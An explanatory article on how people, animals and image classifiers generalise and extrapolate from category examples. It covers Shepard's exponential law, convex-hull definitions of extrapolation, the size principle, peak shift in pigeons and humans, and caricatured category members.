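# Extrapolation in category learning: how people, animals and image classifiers generalise beyond their examples

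## What do generalisation and extrapolation mean in the study of categories?

Category learning is how a person, an animal or a machine learns to sort things into groups, such as dogs and cats or edible and poisonous mushrooms. No learner meets every member of a category, so categories are useful mostly for dealing with new members. Psychologists call this generalisation, which Thalmann and Schulz (2025) define broadly as using earlier knowledge to respond to objects the learner has not observed before. Wu, Meder and Schulz (2024), in *Unifying principles of generalization*, divide the research into two traditions. In studies of concept learning, which is much the same as category learning, learners give a label, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, while in studies of function learning they estimate a quantity, such as how many hours of study it takes to pass a test.

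Some new items are harder to generalise to than others. A learner interpolates when responding to an item that lies among the known cases, such as a grey halfway between two familiar greys, and extrapolates when responding to one that lies outside them, such as a grey darker than any it has seen. This distinction is easy to draw for greys but much harder for things that vary in several ways at once, and researchers do not all mean the same thing by "extrapolation".

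### A typical experiment

Psychologists mostly study this with artificial categories, which participants don't already know. *Similar to the category, but not the exemplars* (Conaway and Kurtz, 2016) describes a fairly standard case. Thirty undergraduates learned to classify squares that varied in size and shade. There were seven side lengths, from 2.5 to 7.1 cm, and seven shades, from nearly black to nearly white, which makes 49 possible squares. On each of 96 trials, the participant saw one square, clicked a button marked "Alpha" or "Beta", and was then shown the correct answer. By the end, participants typically scored perfectly. This training phase used only six of the 49 squares, four from one category and two from the other. Each of those two appeared twice as often as each of the four, so that both labels came up equally often.

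In the transfer phase, participants saw all 49 squares and clicked the same two buttons, but without being told whether they were right. Feedback would have taught them about items that were supposed to be new. Repeating the items may also teach people about them, though more slowly. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky (1989) recalls an earlier study in which two heavily practised people seemed to have added the repeated test items to their memory of each category, so the later experiment presented each new item only twice. Nosofsky also points out that new items have no correct answer, because the experimenter never assigned them to a category.

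Lee, Wills and Schlegelmilch (2026), in *Is Generalization General?*, reduced the design to one dimension. Some of their participants sorted fictitious minerals, shown as grey rectangles. They learned the labels of two greys, the third and the sixth in a series of eight, from 24 trials with feedback, and then judged all eight without feedback. Plotting such judgments against the shade gives a generalisation gradient, the curve that shows how a learned response changes as test items get further from the trained one.

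### Psychological space

To say that an item lies "among" or "away from" others, we need a way to measure distance. Physical units such as centimetres and grey levels provide one, but equal physical steps may not seem equal. For example, two notes an octave apart differ greatly in frequency, yet people readily generalise from one to the other. Thalmann and Schulz explain that this is why a helix describes the mental representation of pitch well. Psychologists therefore try to place stimuli in a psychological space, where distance represents how different two things seem to the observer. They usually construct this space with multidimensional scaling.

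The technique starts from a table of how similar, or how confusable, every pair of items is. Nosofsky built such a table from the mistakes people made when identifying figures. The sixteen figures were semicircles with a line drawn from the centre, in four sizes about 0.3 mm apart and with the line at four angles four degrees apart. People saw a figure for 150 milliseconds, then pressed one button for its size and another for its angle. They identified the smallest figure with the lowest angle correctly 116 times out of 340, mistook it for its neighbour in size 52 times and for its neighbour in angle 46 times, and never mistook it for the largest figure with the highest angle.

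To turn the table into a map, a program gives each figure provisional coordinates, computes the distance between every pair, converts the distances into predicted confusions (the closer the pair, the more confusions), and shifts the coordinates until the predictions fit the table as well as they can. In two dimensions the distance is

d = (w₁·|Δ₁|ʳ + w₂·|Δ₂|ʳ)^(1/r)

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences between the two figures on the two dimensions. If r is 1, the weighted differences simply add up, like blocks walked on a street grid. If r is 2, the distance is a straight line. The weights w₁ and w₂ sum to one and stand for attention: someone who attends mainly to angle in effect stretches the map along the angle dimension and shrinks it along the other.

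The map was close to a regular four-by-four grid, with size along one axis and angle along the other, and it accounted for 97% of the variance in the confusions. The program had no instructions to look for size and angle, so it could have found the position of the line's tip instead if people had been using that. Other groups of students sorted the same figures into two categories under four different schemes. The map, with three further numbers fitted for each scheme, accounted for between 95.2% and 99.6% of the variance in their choices. Attention made a large difference to the model's predictions. In the scheme based on angle, one untrained figure lay close to a trained member of Category 2, and the model gave it an 18% chance of a Category 1 response with equal attention to both dimensions. With attention shifted towards angle, the predicted chance rose to 56%, and the students chose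 Category 1 57% of the time. These results cover only people who learned the task reasonably well, because Nosofsky left out those who fell short of a set accuracy. In the angle scheme, that excluded about half of them.

Researchers can use confusions to measure similarity only when people actually mistake one thing for another. For photographs of birds and butterflies, they collect judgments of similarity instead. In *The Pictures by Category and Similarity (PiCS) database*, Robbins, Hout and colleagues (2025) placed 36 pictures at a time around the edge of a screen and asked people to drag them into the middle, with similar-looking ones close together. They used the distance in pixels between two pictures to measure how different they seemed, and from these arrangements computed a map of 1,200 pictures in ten dimensions. The usual diagnostic plot suggested about four dimensions, but they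 chose ten partly because earlier work had persuaded them that too many dimensions do less harm than too few.

The method also assumes that A is as similar to B as B is to A. *The Limited Place in Cognitive Space* objects more broadly to the dominance of distance models, arguing that their geometry limits what they can capture. A psychological space is therefore a model that reflects some of the modeller's choices, and a claim that an item lies "outside" the trained region depends on those choices.

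### Three senses of extrapolation

In its simplest sense, extrapolation means going beyond the trained range on a single dimension. In the experiment with the greys, the fourth and fifth shades lie between the two trained ones, and the first, second, seventh and eighth lie beyond them. Research on machine vision uses the same idea. *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026), for example, describes training a network on some degrees of rotation or shift and testing it on the rest.

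When items vary on two or more dimensions, many researchers use the convex hull of the training points to define extrapolation. The hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins placed at those points. Formally, it contains every weighted average of the training points, where the weights are non-negative and add up to one. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, state the usual definition, in which a new item calls for interpolation if it lies inside the hull or on its edge, and for extrapolation if it lies outside.

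A new item can lie within the trained range on every dimension and still fall outside the hull. A simplified version of the squares experiment, with three training items, shows how. Sizes run from 1 (smallest) to 7 and shades from 1 (darkest) to 7, and each square is written as (size, lightness). There are two Alphas, a small dark square at (1, 1) and a large light one at (7, 7), and one Beta, a large dark square at (7, 1). A new small light square at (2, 6) is between the trained squares in both size and shade, so on each dimension taken alone this is interpolation. The hull, however, is the triangle with the three trained squares at its corners, and every point in it is a weighted average of those squares. None of the three has a lightness number larger than its size number, so no weighted average of them can either. The new square, with lightness 6 and size 2, must therefore lie outside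 the hull. The square (5, 3), which is the plain average of the three, lies inside. In the real experiment, nine squares in the untrained corner were, like (2, 6), within the trained range on each dimension but outside the hull.

A new combination of familiar values can lie inside or outside the hull. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026), a paper on statistical prediction, uses "combinatorial extrapolation" for problems in which the training data vary one factor at a time and the test data vary several together. If the factors are doses of two drugs, the term covers both a small dose of each, which may well lie inside the hull, and a large dose of each, which may well lie outside it.

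Whether an item falls inside the hull also depends on the choice of map. Stretching a dimension evenly, as attention does in Nosofsky's formula, changes the distances between items but moves nothing into or out of the hull. Bending a scale, so that the step from 1 to 2 counts for more than the step from 6 to 7, can move an item into or out of the hull, though the trained range on that dimension still covers the same items. Adding dimensions has a more drastic effect. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that once the dimensions outnumber the training points, a new point will almost never fall inside the hull, and computing the hull becomes pointless. This is a serious problem for photographs with thousands of pixels, but a minor one for squares with two dimensions.

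In the remaining sense of extrapolation, a learner applies a relation to features that never varied in training. The range and the hull are not much help here. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) gives the example that anyone who hears "if glork then frum", and then "glork", can infer "frum" without having met either word before. Marcus asked whether a network of simple connected units could do this without symbols and variables. A year later, Marcus and colleagues showed that seven-month-old infants recognise a pattern such as ABA in syllables they have not heard before. People can also transfer relations between categories of objects. In an experiment described by Thalmann and Schulz, Goldwater and colleagues taught people to distinguish rows of three bars whose lengths increased steadily from rows whose lengths did not. The participants then applied the distinction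 to circles that differed in luminance. *Relational discovery in category learning*, the paper by Goldwater and colleagues, adds that how well a training sequence worked depended on whether the learner was looking for a rule or concentrating on the examples.

In geometric terms, this kind of transfer almost automatically counts as extrapolation. If a feature stays constant throughout training, the hull has no width in that direction, so any change in the feature falls outside it. But this description is not very informative, because the order of the values connects the circles to the bars, and a measure of closeness leaves that order out.

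### Why the training items never settle the answer

Two people can classify every training item correctly and still disagree about the small light square at (2, 6). The square is six steps from each Alpha and ten from the Beta when the differences on the two dimensions are added, so a person who goes by resemblance will call it an Alpha. A person who has noticed that size and lightness match in the Alphas (small with dark, large with light) but not in the Beta will call it a Beta.

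In the full experiment, the six trained squares leave 43 others. These can be labelled in 2⁴³ ways, nearly nine trillion, that all fit the feedback. Training on more squares would reduce that number, but the feedback still wouldn't determine the label of any untrained square. If a learner nevertheless responds to new items consistently, something besides the training items must be responsible. Researchers call it an inductive bias, meaning a preference among generalisations that fit the training items equally well.

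People do not all share the same bias. For the nine squares in the untrained corner, 20 of Conaway and Kurtz's 30 participants mostly chose the category whose members were nearer and 9 mostly chose the one whose members were farther away, although the two groups had learned the training squares equally well. Lee and colleagues found a similar split with their greys. Past the trained shade, some people's responses fell off, while others' stayed high or kept rising. Of the 265 participants whom the researchers could classify with confidence in their first experiment, 34 showed the fall. Falling gradients were about 20% more common when the question concerned one label alone than when people had to weigh the two labels against each other. So a gradient reflects the experimenter's question as well as the person's bias.

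Some human biases are still regular enough to describe. Sanborn, Heller and colleagues note that people learn a category faster when one separable dimension, such as size, determines membership than when they need two. Wu and colleagues discuss a preference for the narrowest hypothesis that covers the examples, which is reasonable if the examples are drawn from the category itself rather than at random from everything.

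The same problem arises for machines. An image classifier is a model, usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a category label. Its makers train it on many labelled pictures, adjusting its internal numbers to reduce a score called cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, point out that infinitely many settings of those numbers bring the score close to zero on the training pictures, and that many of these settings do very poorly on new pictures. A network can even fit a training set with random labels, but its accuracy on new pictures is then about the same as guessing.

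## How does a learned response weaken with distance from what was learned?

The simplest bias to study appears after training on a single item. Learners usually respond less strongly to a new item the more it differs from the trained one. Every item that differs from the trained one lies outside the trained range, so this is extrapolation in the range sense. The main question is how quickly the response falls off.

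Guttman and Kalish (1956) measured the fall in pigeons. Each bird learned to peck at a small key lit by light of a single wavelength, and received food at unpredictable intervals for doing so. The trained wavelength was 530, 550, 580 or 600 nanometres, depending on the bird. The researchers then stopped the food and counted each bird's pecks while showing it various wavelengths in random order. Animals whose rewards came at unpredictable times keep responding long after the rewards stop, so a single bird could supply a complete generalisation gradient. The birds pecked most at the trained wavelength, and less and less at wavelengths further from it in either direction. (If a bird also learns that a second colour brings no food, the peak itself can move.)

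Guttman and Kalish found no evidence that the gradients were wider in the parts of the spectrum where pigeons tell colours apart poorly, according to a research abstract reposted in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*. They should have been wider there if the birds pecked at neighbouring colours only because they mistook them for the trained one. So a bird may peck at a colour that it can distinguish from the trained one.

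Pigeons generalise much as other animals do. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed work on animals from insects to birds and concluded that patterns of generalisation depend little on the kind of animal. They suggest this is because nervous systems share some general properties, because only a few ways of coping with unfamiliar stimuli can evolve, or both.

### Shepard's law

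In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that gradients from very different experiments have the same shape, provided that one measures distance in psychological space. In this "universal law of generalisation", the probability of extending a response from one item to another at distance d is

g(d) = exp(−m·d)

where m sets how steep the curve is. Each further unit of distance removes the same proportion of what is left. If the response halves over the first unit, it is down to a quarter after two units and an eighth after three.

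Colours show why the measure of distance matters. Red and violet lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, yet people find them more alike than either is to green. Similarity would therefore fall and then rise again if plotted against difference in wavelength. Shepard used judgements of fourteen colours to compute a map on which they lie close to a circle, with red and violet fairly near each other. Similarity falls along a single exponential curve as distance on this map increases. The pigeons' pecks gave a similar curve, although the wavelengths used with them covered too little of the spectrum to reveal a circle.

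Deriving the map from the same data as the curve does not make the result circular, because the scaling program uses only the rank order of the pairs, as Chater and Vitányi (2003) explain in *The generalized universal law of generalization*. It looks for positions that put the most easily confused pair closest together, the next pair next closest, and so on. A straight line or a bell shape would satisfy this just as well as an exponential, so the shape is a real finding. However, such maps are symmetric, so they cannot show that people confuse complex things with simple ones more often than the reverse.

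Chater and Vitányi call the evidence for the law impressive. It includes confusions between speech sounds and between circles of different sizes, as well as the colour data from people and pigeons. Cheng (2000) let honeybees find sugar water in a container at one location, then put containers elsewhere, and the bees' responses also fell off exponentially with distance. Data on Morse code signals show much the same pattern, even when the analysis doesn't assume an ordinary geometric space.

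The exponential curve also appears when nobody teaches the categories. In *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, Alvarez asked people to make up names for unfamiliar objects. The probability that two objects received the same name fell exponentially with their dissimilarity.

### Deriving the curve

Shepard also tried to explain why the curve has this shape. Suppose a bird eats an unfamiliar berry and falls ill. Things that cause this illness occupy a region of psychological space, which Shepard called a consequential region. The bird knows that the region includes this berry, but not how large it is or exactly where it lies. The chance that a second berry is also harmful is then the chance that a region containing the first berry also contains the second.

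In one dimension the region is an interval, assumed for now to have a known length s. The first berry is at 0 and the second is a distance d to its right. Because the interval covers the first berry, its left end lies between −s and 0, and without further information every position in that range is equally likely. The interval also covers the second berry if its left end lies between d − s and 0. That range has length s − d, so the chance of covering both is (s − d)/s, or zero if d is greater than s. For example, an interval of length 20 that covers the first berry has a 75% chance of covering another berry 5 units away.

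The bird doesn't know s, so it has to average over the possible lengths, giving each a weight p(s):

g(d) = ∫ p(s)·(s − d)/s ds, with s running from d to infinity.

If p(s) = m²·s·exp(−ms), the factor s cancels the s in the denominator, leaving the integral of m²·(s − d)·exp(−ms). Substituting u = s − d gives exp(−md) times the integral of m²·u·exp(−mu) from zero to infinity. That integral equals 1, so g(d) = exp(−md), which is Shepard's law.

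Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, justify the exponential part of this p(s) by arguing that a learner with no advance information about sizes should use the distribution with the greatest entropy, which is the one that assumes least. For lengths with a given average, that distribution is m·exp(−ms). The additional factor s comes from knowing that the region covers the first berry, since a region twice as long is twice as likely to cover any particular point.

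Shepard and Kannappan also report that the result depends "remarkably little" on the prior p(s), the probabilities the learner assigns in advance. The table compares three versions of p(s), all with an average length of 20.

| Distance from the trained item | p(s) = m²·s·exp(−ms), with m = 0.1 | All lengths from 0 to 40 equally likely | Length exactly 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 62% | 75% |
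| 10 | 37% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | 0% |
| 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

An experiment could hardly tell the first two apart. The last one, where the learner knows the length exactly, gives a straight line down to zero. As distance grows, g can fall at a constant or slowing rate but never at an increasing one, because its second derivative is p(d)/d, which is never negative. Only the p(s) used above gives an exact exponential.

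A bird probably doesn't compute integrals, so Shepard and Kannappan built a small network that behaves in much the same way without them. Twenty input units stood for twenty stimuli, such as tones of different pitch. Each input activated a cone of hidden units above it, and units higher up covered wider ranges of inputs but responded more weakly. Each hidden unit acted as one candidate region. Reward strengthened the links between the active hidden units and the response. A new stimulus activated fewer of these units the further it was from the rewarded one, and the response fell off exponentially with distance.

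The network's gradients also changed with experience. The network first learned ten responses in turn, each to the same five neighbouring stimuli and no others. When it then learned a new response to just one of the five, that response dropped more sharply at the edges of the group than it would have without the earlier training. A gradient measured in an adult animal may likewise partly reflect distinctions the animal learned earlier.

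### Several examples and the size principle

Shepard's derivation covers only one trained item. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) extended it to several, using Bayes' rule. The learner considers many hypotheses about where the category's boundaries lie, and each new example changes how probable they are. To judge a new item, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that include it. Wu and colleagues see this as a compromise between the rule and similarity traditions, because each hypothesis has a sharp edge, like a rule, but the summed probability falls smoothly with distance, like similarity.

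Suppose the healthy levels of a hormone span either 10 units or 20, the shorter interval lies inside the longer one, and both seem equally plausible at first. A healthy patient then has a level inside both. If healthy levels are spread evenly, that level has a probability density of 1/10 under the shorter interval and 1/20 under the longer one, which favours the shorter 2 to 1. Each further healthy patient with a level inside both doubles the odds, so they reach 8 to 1 after three patients and 4,096 to 1 after twelve. In general, a hypothesis of a given size has likelihood 1/sizeⁿ after n examples that fit it. Tenenbaum and Griffiths call this preference for small hypotheses the size principle. A level that only the longer interval includes therefore has a one in three chance of being healthy after one patient, and one in nine after three.

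The calculation assumes strong sampling, in which the examples are drawn from the category itself, as when someone deliberately picks healthy patients. Under weak sampling, the examples come from a wider population and the learner finds out which ones belong to the category. If a doctor tests whoever walks in and finds three healthy people with levels inside both intervals, the odds between the two intervals stay at 1 to 1, however many such people come in. Weakly sampled examples can rule out hypotheses that exclude them, but they don't favour small hypotheses over large ones.

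Shepard's original theory used weak sampling. Strong sampling changes generalisation even with one example, because the likelihood of 1/s exactly cancels the advantage that long regions gained by being more likely to cover the trained item. In the table's first column, the chance of generalising to an item 10 units away would drop from 37% to about 15%. The reasonable assumption depends on where the examples come from. Strong sampling makes good sense in a case Wu and colleagues give, where a parent or teacher chooses informative examples of a word's meaning.

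According to *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, the size principle is not yet as well established as Shepard's law, partly because most tests of it require additional assumptions. The paper introduces a more direct test and finds support for the principle in varied datasets.

### Do more examples narrow or widen generalisation?

Under strong sampling, more examples from the same range should make people more cautious about generalising outside it. Navarro and colleagues had found this narrowing in earlier experiments, some of which showed the examples as dots on a line. In research on learning two categories at once, people tended to do the opposite, putting more of the doubtful items in the more frequent category. In *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, Hendrickson, Perfors, Navarro and colleagues (2019) asked whether this difference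 was real or just came from different materials and questions.

Participants saw rectangles with a vertical line inside, which varied in position for some and in height for others. On a scale from 0 to 100, the members of Category A ranged from 21 to 43. Some participants saw four members and others saw twelve from the same range. All the examples stayed on the screen throughout the test, so memory played little part. The important test items had values from 45 to 70.

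In the first experiment, everyone also saw four members of Category B, with values from 73 to 87. Eight extra examples of A made people 7.4 percentage points more likely to assign the items in the gap to A (95% interval 2.5 to 12.5). When people rated the probability instead of choosing, the increase was only 2 points, and the data were more consistent with no effect than with an increase. In the second experiment, which had no Category B, the eight extra examples made people 13.3 points less likely to say that the same items belonged to the category, and lowered their probability ratings by 12.4 points. These items lay within the overall trained range in the first experiment but outside it in the second.

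Neither leading model predicts both results. Exemplar models, which add up a new item's similarity to every stored example, predict widening with two categories because twelve examples of A add more similarity than four do. When adapted to a single category, they usually predict widening or no change. The Bayesian model with strong sampling predicts narrowing in both cases.

Hendrickson and colleagues suspected that people assume different things about how the examples were chosen when they learn one category than when they learn two. With one, it's natural to suppose that the experimenter picked examples from that category. With two, the experimenter may have taken whatever objects came up. In that case, the category with more examples is probably more common, and a doubtful object is more likely to belong to it. A third experiment tested this with different cover stories. Some participants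 heard that the computer had chosen sixteen objects at random, of which twelve were A. Others heard that a helpful teacher had added eight examples of A. People who heard the random story extended Category A further than people who saw only four examples of it and heard neither story. Those who heard about the teacher responded much like the four-example group, and the data favoured no difference between these two groups by about nine to one.

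Beliefs about sampling therefore matter. But if people had fully assumed strong sampling, the teacher's examples should have narrowed the category, and they only removed the widening. Hendrickson and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian explanation of the two-category results is rather post hoc, because the model doesn't predict when people will switch from one sampling assumption to the other.

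### Gaussian curves, confusions and natural images

Some gradients aren't exponential. In several of Nosofsky's datasets, where people identified stimuli one at a time, confusions followed a Gaussian curve, exp(−d²), which is flat near the trained item and then drops quickly. At half a unit of distance, the Gaussian is at 78% of its peak and the exponential is at 61%. At two units, the Gaussian is at 2% and the exponential is at 14%. Shepard's derivation can't produce this flat top in one dimension, because its gradient never gets steeper with distance, whatever p(s) is chosen.

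Shepard attributed the Gaussian to noise in perception. When stimuli are so similar that people often confuse them, random errors round off the sharp peak of the exponential. People did often mistake one of Nosofsky's semicircles for its neighbour. Researchers could use this explanation to excuse any curve that didn't fit the law, unless they checked separately whether people could tell the stimuli apart. If people can, the law predicts an exponential curve.

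Chater and Vitányi raise the more basic problem that much of the data may not concern generalisation at all. Someone who has learned to call a pale red "blib" and a bright red "gilp" might later call the pale red "gilp", either because they forgot the right word or because they decided that "gilp" covers other reds too. In identification tasks, people are told to give the exact name, so most wrong answers are probably lapses of memory. Chater and Vitányi suspect that people are much less uniform when they generalise deliberately. They cite an experiment by Stewart and Chater in which people classified items that fell between a variable category and a less variable one. Increasing the difference in variability pushed some people towards one category and some towards the other.

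Lee and colleagues' results with greys support this suspicion, since only a minority of people's responses weakened beyond the trained shade. However, those participants had learned two contrasting labels, while Shepard's derivation concerns a single item without a contrasting one.

Most of the classic experiments also used small sets of simple stimuli, such as colours and circles. Marjieh and colleagues (2024) instead tested the law on three sets of natural photographs and found support for it in all three, using more than 200,000 existing similarity judgements and nearly 400,000 new judgements about generalisation. Their study also helps address the complaint about confusions, because participants judged the images rather than trying to recall names. The results are better evidence for a curve that falls steeply and then levels off than for Shepard's explanation of it, since other theories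 lead to the same shape.

### Other explanations of the curve

Chater and Vitányi first redefine the distance between two items as the length of the shortest computer program that turns a representation of either one into the other. A photograph and its negative differ at almost every point, but the program "swap black and white" is very short, so they are close together. This measure also works for things that have no obvious position in a space, such as sentences or pictures with parts.

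The exponential then follows because an outcome with probability p needs a code of about log₂(1/p) bits, so each additional bit corresponds to half the probability. If a person often confuses one item with another, a short code can describe the change between them, and the distance must be small. Chater and Vitányi prove that the law holds for nearly all pairs of items picked at random, including very complex ones, as long as the probabilities are computable. However, the shortest program is not computable in general. They present the result as an idealisation and leave detailed predictions about similarity to further research.

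Sims (2018) starts from the fact that perception has a limited capacity, so observers make errors, some worse than others. According to information theory, under the best policy the probability of each error falls exponentially with its loss (how bad the error is), after allowing for how common each response is overall. If loss grows in proportion to distance, the result is Shepard's curve, and if it grows with the square of distance, the result is a Gaussian. This could explain Nosofsky's exceptions without a separate appeal to noise, but only if the losses are measured independently, because a suitable loss could otherwise be found for almost any curve.

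Frank (2018) argues that the form of the curve shouldn't depend on where a perceptual scale has its zero or how large its units are, and that only the exponential meets this requirement. With an exponential, adding a constant to every distance multiplies all the responses by the same factor, and changing the units only changes m, the rate of decay. A power law such as 1/d fails, since adding 1 to every distance changes the ratios between responses. The argument needs no assumptions about evolution or the consequences of errors, but it does need the right scale, because a Gaussian is also exponential in squared distance.

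These theories can all produce an exponential curve, so measuring the curve more precisely won't separate them, but changing the conditions might. On Sims's account, penalising one kind of mistake more heavily should steepen the gradient in that direction, even without new information about the category. On Shepard's account, as Tenenbaum and Griffiths extended it, the gradient should change when the learner gets more examples or is told something different about where they came from. Hendrickson and colleagues found such changes, and explanations that deal only with pairs of items would need something extra to account for them.

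## Why is the strongest response sometimes to something more extreme than any trained item?

Under Shepard's exponential law, no new item can draw a stronger response than the trained one. Animals break this pattern when they learn about two similar items and only one brings food. In the 1910s, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler trained hens to take grain from the darker of two grey papers, then offered them that darker grey alongside an even darker one. The hens mostly chose the new grey. Psychologists call this transposition, the term also used for moving a tune to another key. Köhler concluded that the hens had learned a relation (take the darker one) rather than a particular shade.

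In 1937 Kenneth Spence argued that an animal could respond most strongly to an item more extreme than any in its training without learning any relation between items. *Peak Shift and Rules in Human Generalization* (Lee, Hayes and Lovibond, 2018) summarises his theory. Reward creates a gradient of excitation, a tendency to respond, centred on the rewarded item. The absence of reward creates a gradient of inhibition, a tendency to hold back, centred on the unrewarded item. The response to any item is its excitation minus its inhibition.

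### Subtracting one gradient from another

Suppose the rewarded item is at 0 and the unrewarded item at 1, both gradients are bell-shaped, and the inhibition is half as strong as the excitation. The response to an item at x is then

exp(−x²/8) − 0.5·exp(−(x − 1)²/8)

| Position of the item | Excitation | Inhibition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unrewarded) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
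| −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| −1 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| −2.5 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The response is strongest at about −0.6, which lies outside the trained range on the side away from the unrewarded item. A bell curve is nearly flat at the top, so moving from 0 to −0.5 reduces excitation by only 0.03. The same move reduces inhibition by 0.06, because the inhibition curve is steeper there.

This also produces transposition. Given the items at 0 and −1, the animal should narrowly prefer −1, as Köhler's hens preferred the darker grey. But given −1 and −2.5, it should again choose −1, whereas an animal that had learned the relation would choose −2.5. The two explanations therefore make different predictions for pairs far from the training items.

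Whether the peak shifts depends on the shape of the gradients. If both are exponentials of equal width, each step beyond the rewarded item shrinks excitation and inhibition by the same proportion, so the difference between them shrinks by that proportion too. With exp(−|x|/2) for excitation and half that height for inhibition, the response is 0.70 at the rewarded item and 0.54 at −0.5, so the peak doesn't move. Spence assumed, and later experiments confirmed, that inhibition is wider than excitation, but this doesn't move the peak either. Spence's explanation therefore needs gradients with rounder tops than Shepard's law allows. Ghirlanda and Enquist conclude that animals' gradients are closer to bell curves than to exponentials, at least when the stimuli differ in kind rather than intensity.

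### Hanson's pigeons

In the late 1950s, Hanson trained pigeons much as Guttman and Kalish had, rewarding them for pecking at a 550 nm light, but some of the birds also learned that a slightly longer wavelength brought no food. Birds trained only with the 550 nm light produced the usual gradient, which peaked at 550. Birds for which 560 nm had gone unrewarded strongly preferred 540 nm, according to Livesey and McLaren (2009), in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*. This displacement of the strongest response is called peak shift. The birds' pecking dropped sharply by 530 nm, which is evidence that they hadn't simply learned to choose the shorter wavelength, since they should then have kept pecking. Peak shift is described as a successful prediction in an abstract from the period, reposted by Behaviorist Book Club, along with an experiment by Honig that predicted transposition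 from generalisation gradients.

Hanson used four different unrewarded wavelengths, and the closer they were to 550, the larger the shift. *Generalization of color by chickens* reports the reverse in chicks, whose peaks shifted less after a fine discrimination than after a coarse one. Spence's theory allows both results. In the formula above, moving the unrewarded item from 1.5 units away to 0.5 reduces the shift from about 0.6 to 0.4. If the inhibition is nine-tenths as strong as the excitation instead of half, the same move increases the shift from about 1.2 to 1.4. A researcher would have to measure the strength of the inhibition separately to make a firm prediction.

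Ghirlanda and Enquist see no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation, in which an animal responds more strongly to an exaggerated object than to the natural one, as when a bird prefers to sit on an oversized egg. They attribute both to interference between things the animal should respond to and things it should not.

### Peak shift or a rule?

People usually behave differently from Hanson's pigeons. Livesey and McLaren list experiments in which people learned to tell apart two stimuli that differed in pitch, weight, brightness, position or line angle. As the test items moved further beyond the trained stimuli, people became increasingly likely to choose the label that fit the relation between those stimuli. This makes sense if people form a rule, since someone who has noticed that the brighter light goes with the left key has no reason to hesitate over a very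 bright light. However, a rising gradient alone doesn't prove that anyone used a rule, because Ghirlanda and Enquist found that animals also often respond more strongly as a stimulus becomes more intense. Hue gives a fairer test because it can change while brightness stays about the same.

Livesey and McLaren taught 32 people to press one key for a slightly yellowish green and another for a slightly bluish green. The two colours were hard to compare because they were very similar and an unrelated task with abstract patterns separated them. The transfer phase used fifteen hues, from greenish yellow to greenish blue. In the first third of this phase, accuracy peaked three steps beyond the trained hues and fell towards the ends of the range, much as it would in pigeons. By the last third, that fall had disappeared. The participants had now seen the whole range of colours and could work out what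 distinguished the original two, although nobody had given them any new information about the right answers.

In a second experiment, Livesey and McLaren asked participants afterwards how the two training colours had differed. Of the 74 who had learned to tell the colours apart reasonably well, 42 could describe the difference, and they showed no peak shift at any stage. The other 32 showed a peak shift early in the transfer phase and then lost it. Livesey and McLaren conclude that people learn associations with particular colours, as animals do, but switch to a rule once they have one they can put into words. The comparison supports this conclusion but does not prove it, because the people who could describe the difference had also done better in training.

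In *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, Lee and Livesey (2018) avoided this problem by changing how useful the rule was. People for whom the rule was less applicable in the transfer phase showed a peak shift, while the others showed a steadily rising gradient. The first group alternated between the two patterns, depending on whether the rule had applied on the previous trial. This suggests that a person can know both the rule and the particular colours, and use whichever seems appropriate. Peak shift also appears when a rule would be hard to state. *Revisiting peak shift on an artificial dimension* describes earlier work in which pigeons and people showed similar peak-shifted gradients after learning categories of complex patterns.

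A group's average ratings can also show a peak shift when hardly any individual's do. Suppose participants rate three hues, running from the trained one to the most extreme. Half go by similarity and give ratings of 90, 80 and 20, while the other half follow a rule and give ratings of 70, 85 and 90. The averages are 80, 82.5 and 55, so the middle hue has the highest average even though nobody rated it highest.

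Lee, Hayes and Lovibond found a mixture of people who followed a rule and people who went by similarity. In their second experiment, an aqua circle came with an electric shock three times out of four, and a circle of a slightly different hue never did. People then rated how likely a shock was for eleven hues between green and blue. On average, the 33 people who had learned about both circles showed a peak shift, with the highest ratings one step beyond the aqua circle. Of these, 14 reported a rule such as "the bluer, the more likely", and their ratings rose across the range. Another 18 said they had gone by similarity to the aqua circle, and their ratings fell off on both sides. This group's ratings showed no reliable difference between the aqua circle and the next hue along, and only one of the 18 had a clear peak shift. In the first experiment, where the circles predicted snacks from a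 vending machine, 34 people followed a rule and 11 went by similarity, and the average showed no reliable peak shift.

Averaging can't explain the pigeon results, because individual birds tend to produce very similar peak-shifted curves. It could explain some of the human results, possibly including Livesey and McLaren's, since their 32 participants' responses were also averaged.

### Caricatures in categories

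People can also regard an extreme member of a category as its best example. Silliman and Kurtz (2021), in *Extrapolation Under Caricatured Representations*, trace this idea to Barsalou, who pointed out in 1985 that some categories serve a goal, such as "things not to eat on a diet", where a typical member is very high in calories rather than average. Psychologists call such members ideals or caricatures, and have found them in ordinary categories too.

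Like peak shift, caricatures depend on contrast. Goldstone found in 1996 that they appear when the task presents categories as related, but not when it presents each one in isolation. Levering and Kurtz later found that people find a category's more extreme members typical if the category lies at one end of a dimension, but find the middle ones typical if it has neighbours on both sides. In 2010 Davis and Love asked people who had learned contrasting categories to produce an average member of one, and their answers were shifted away from the contrasting category.

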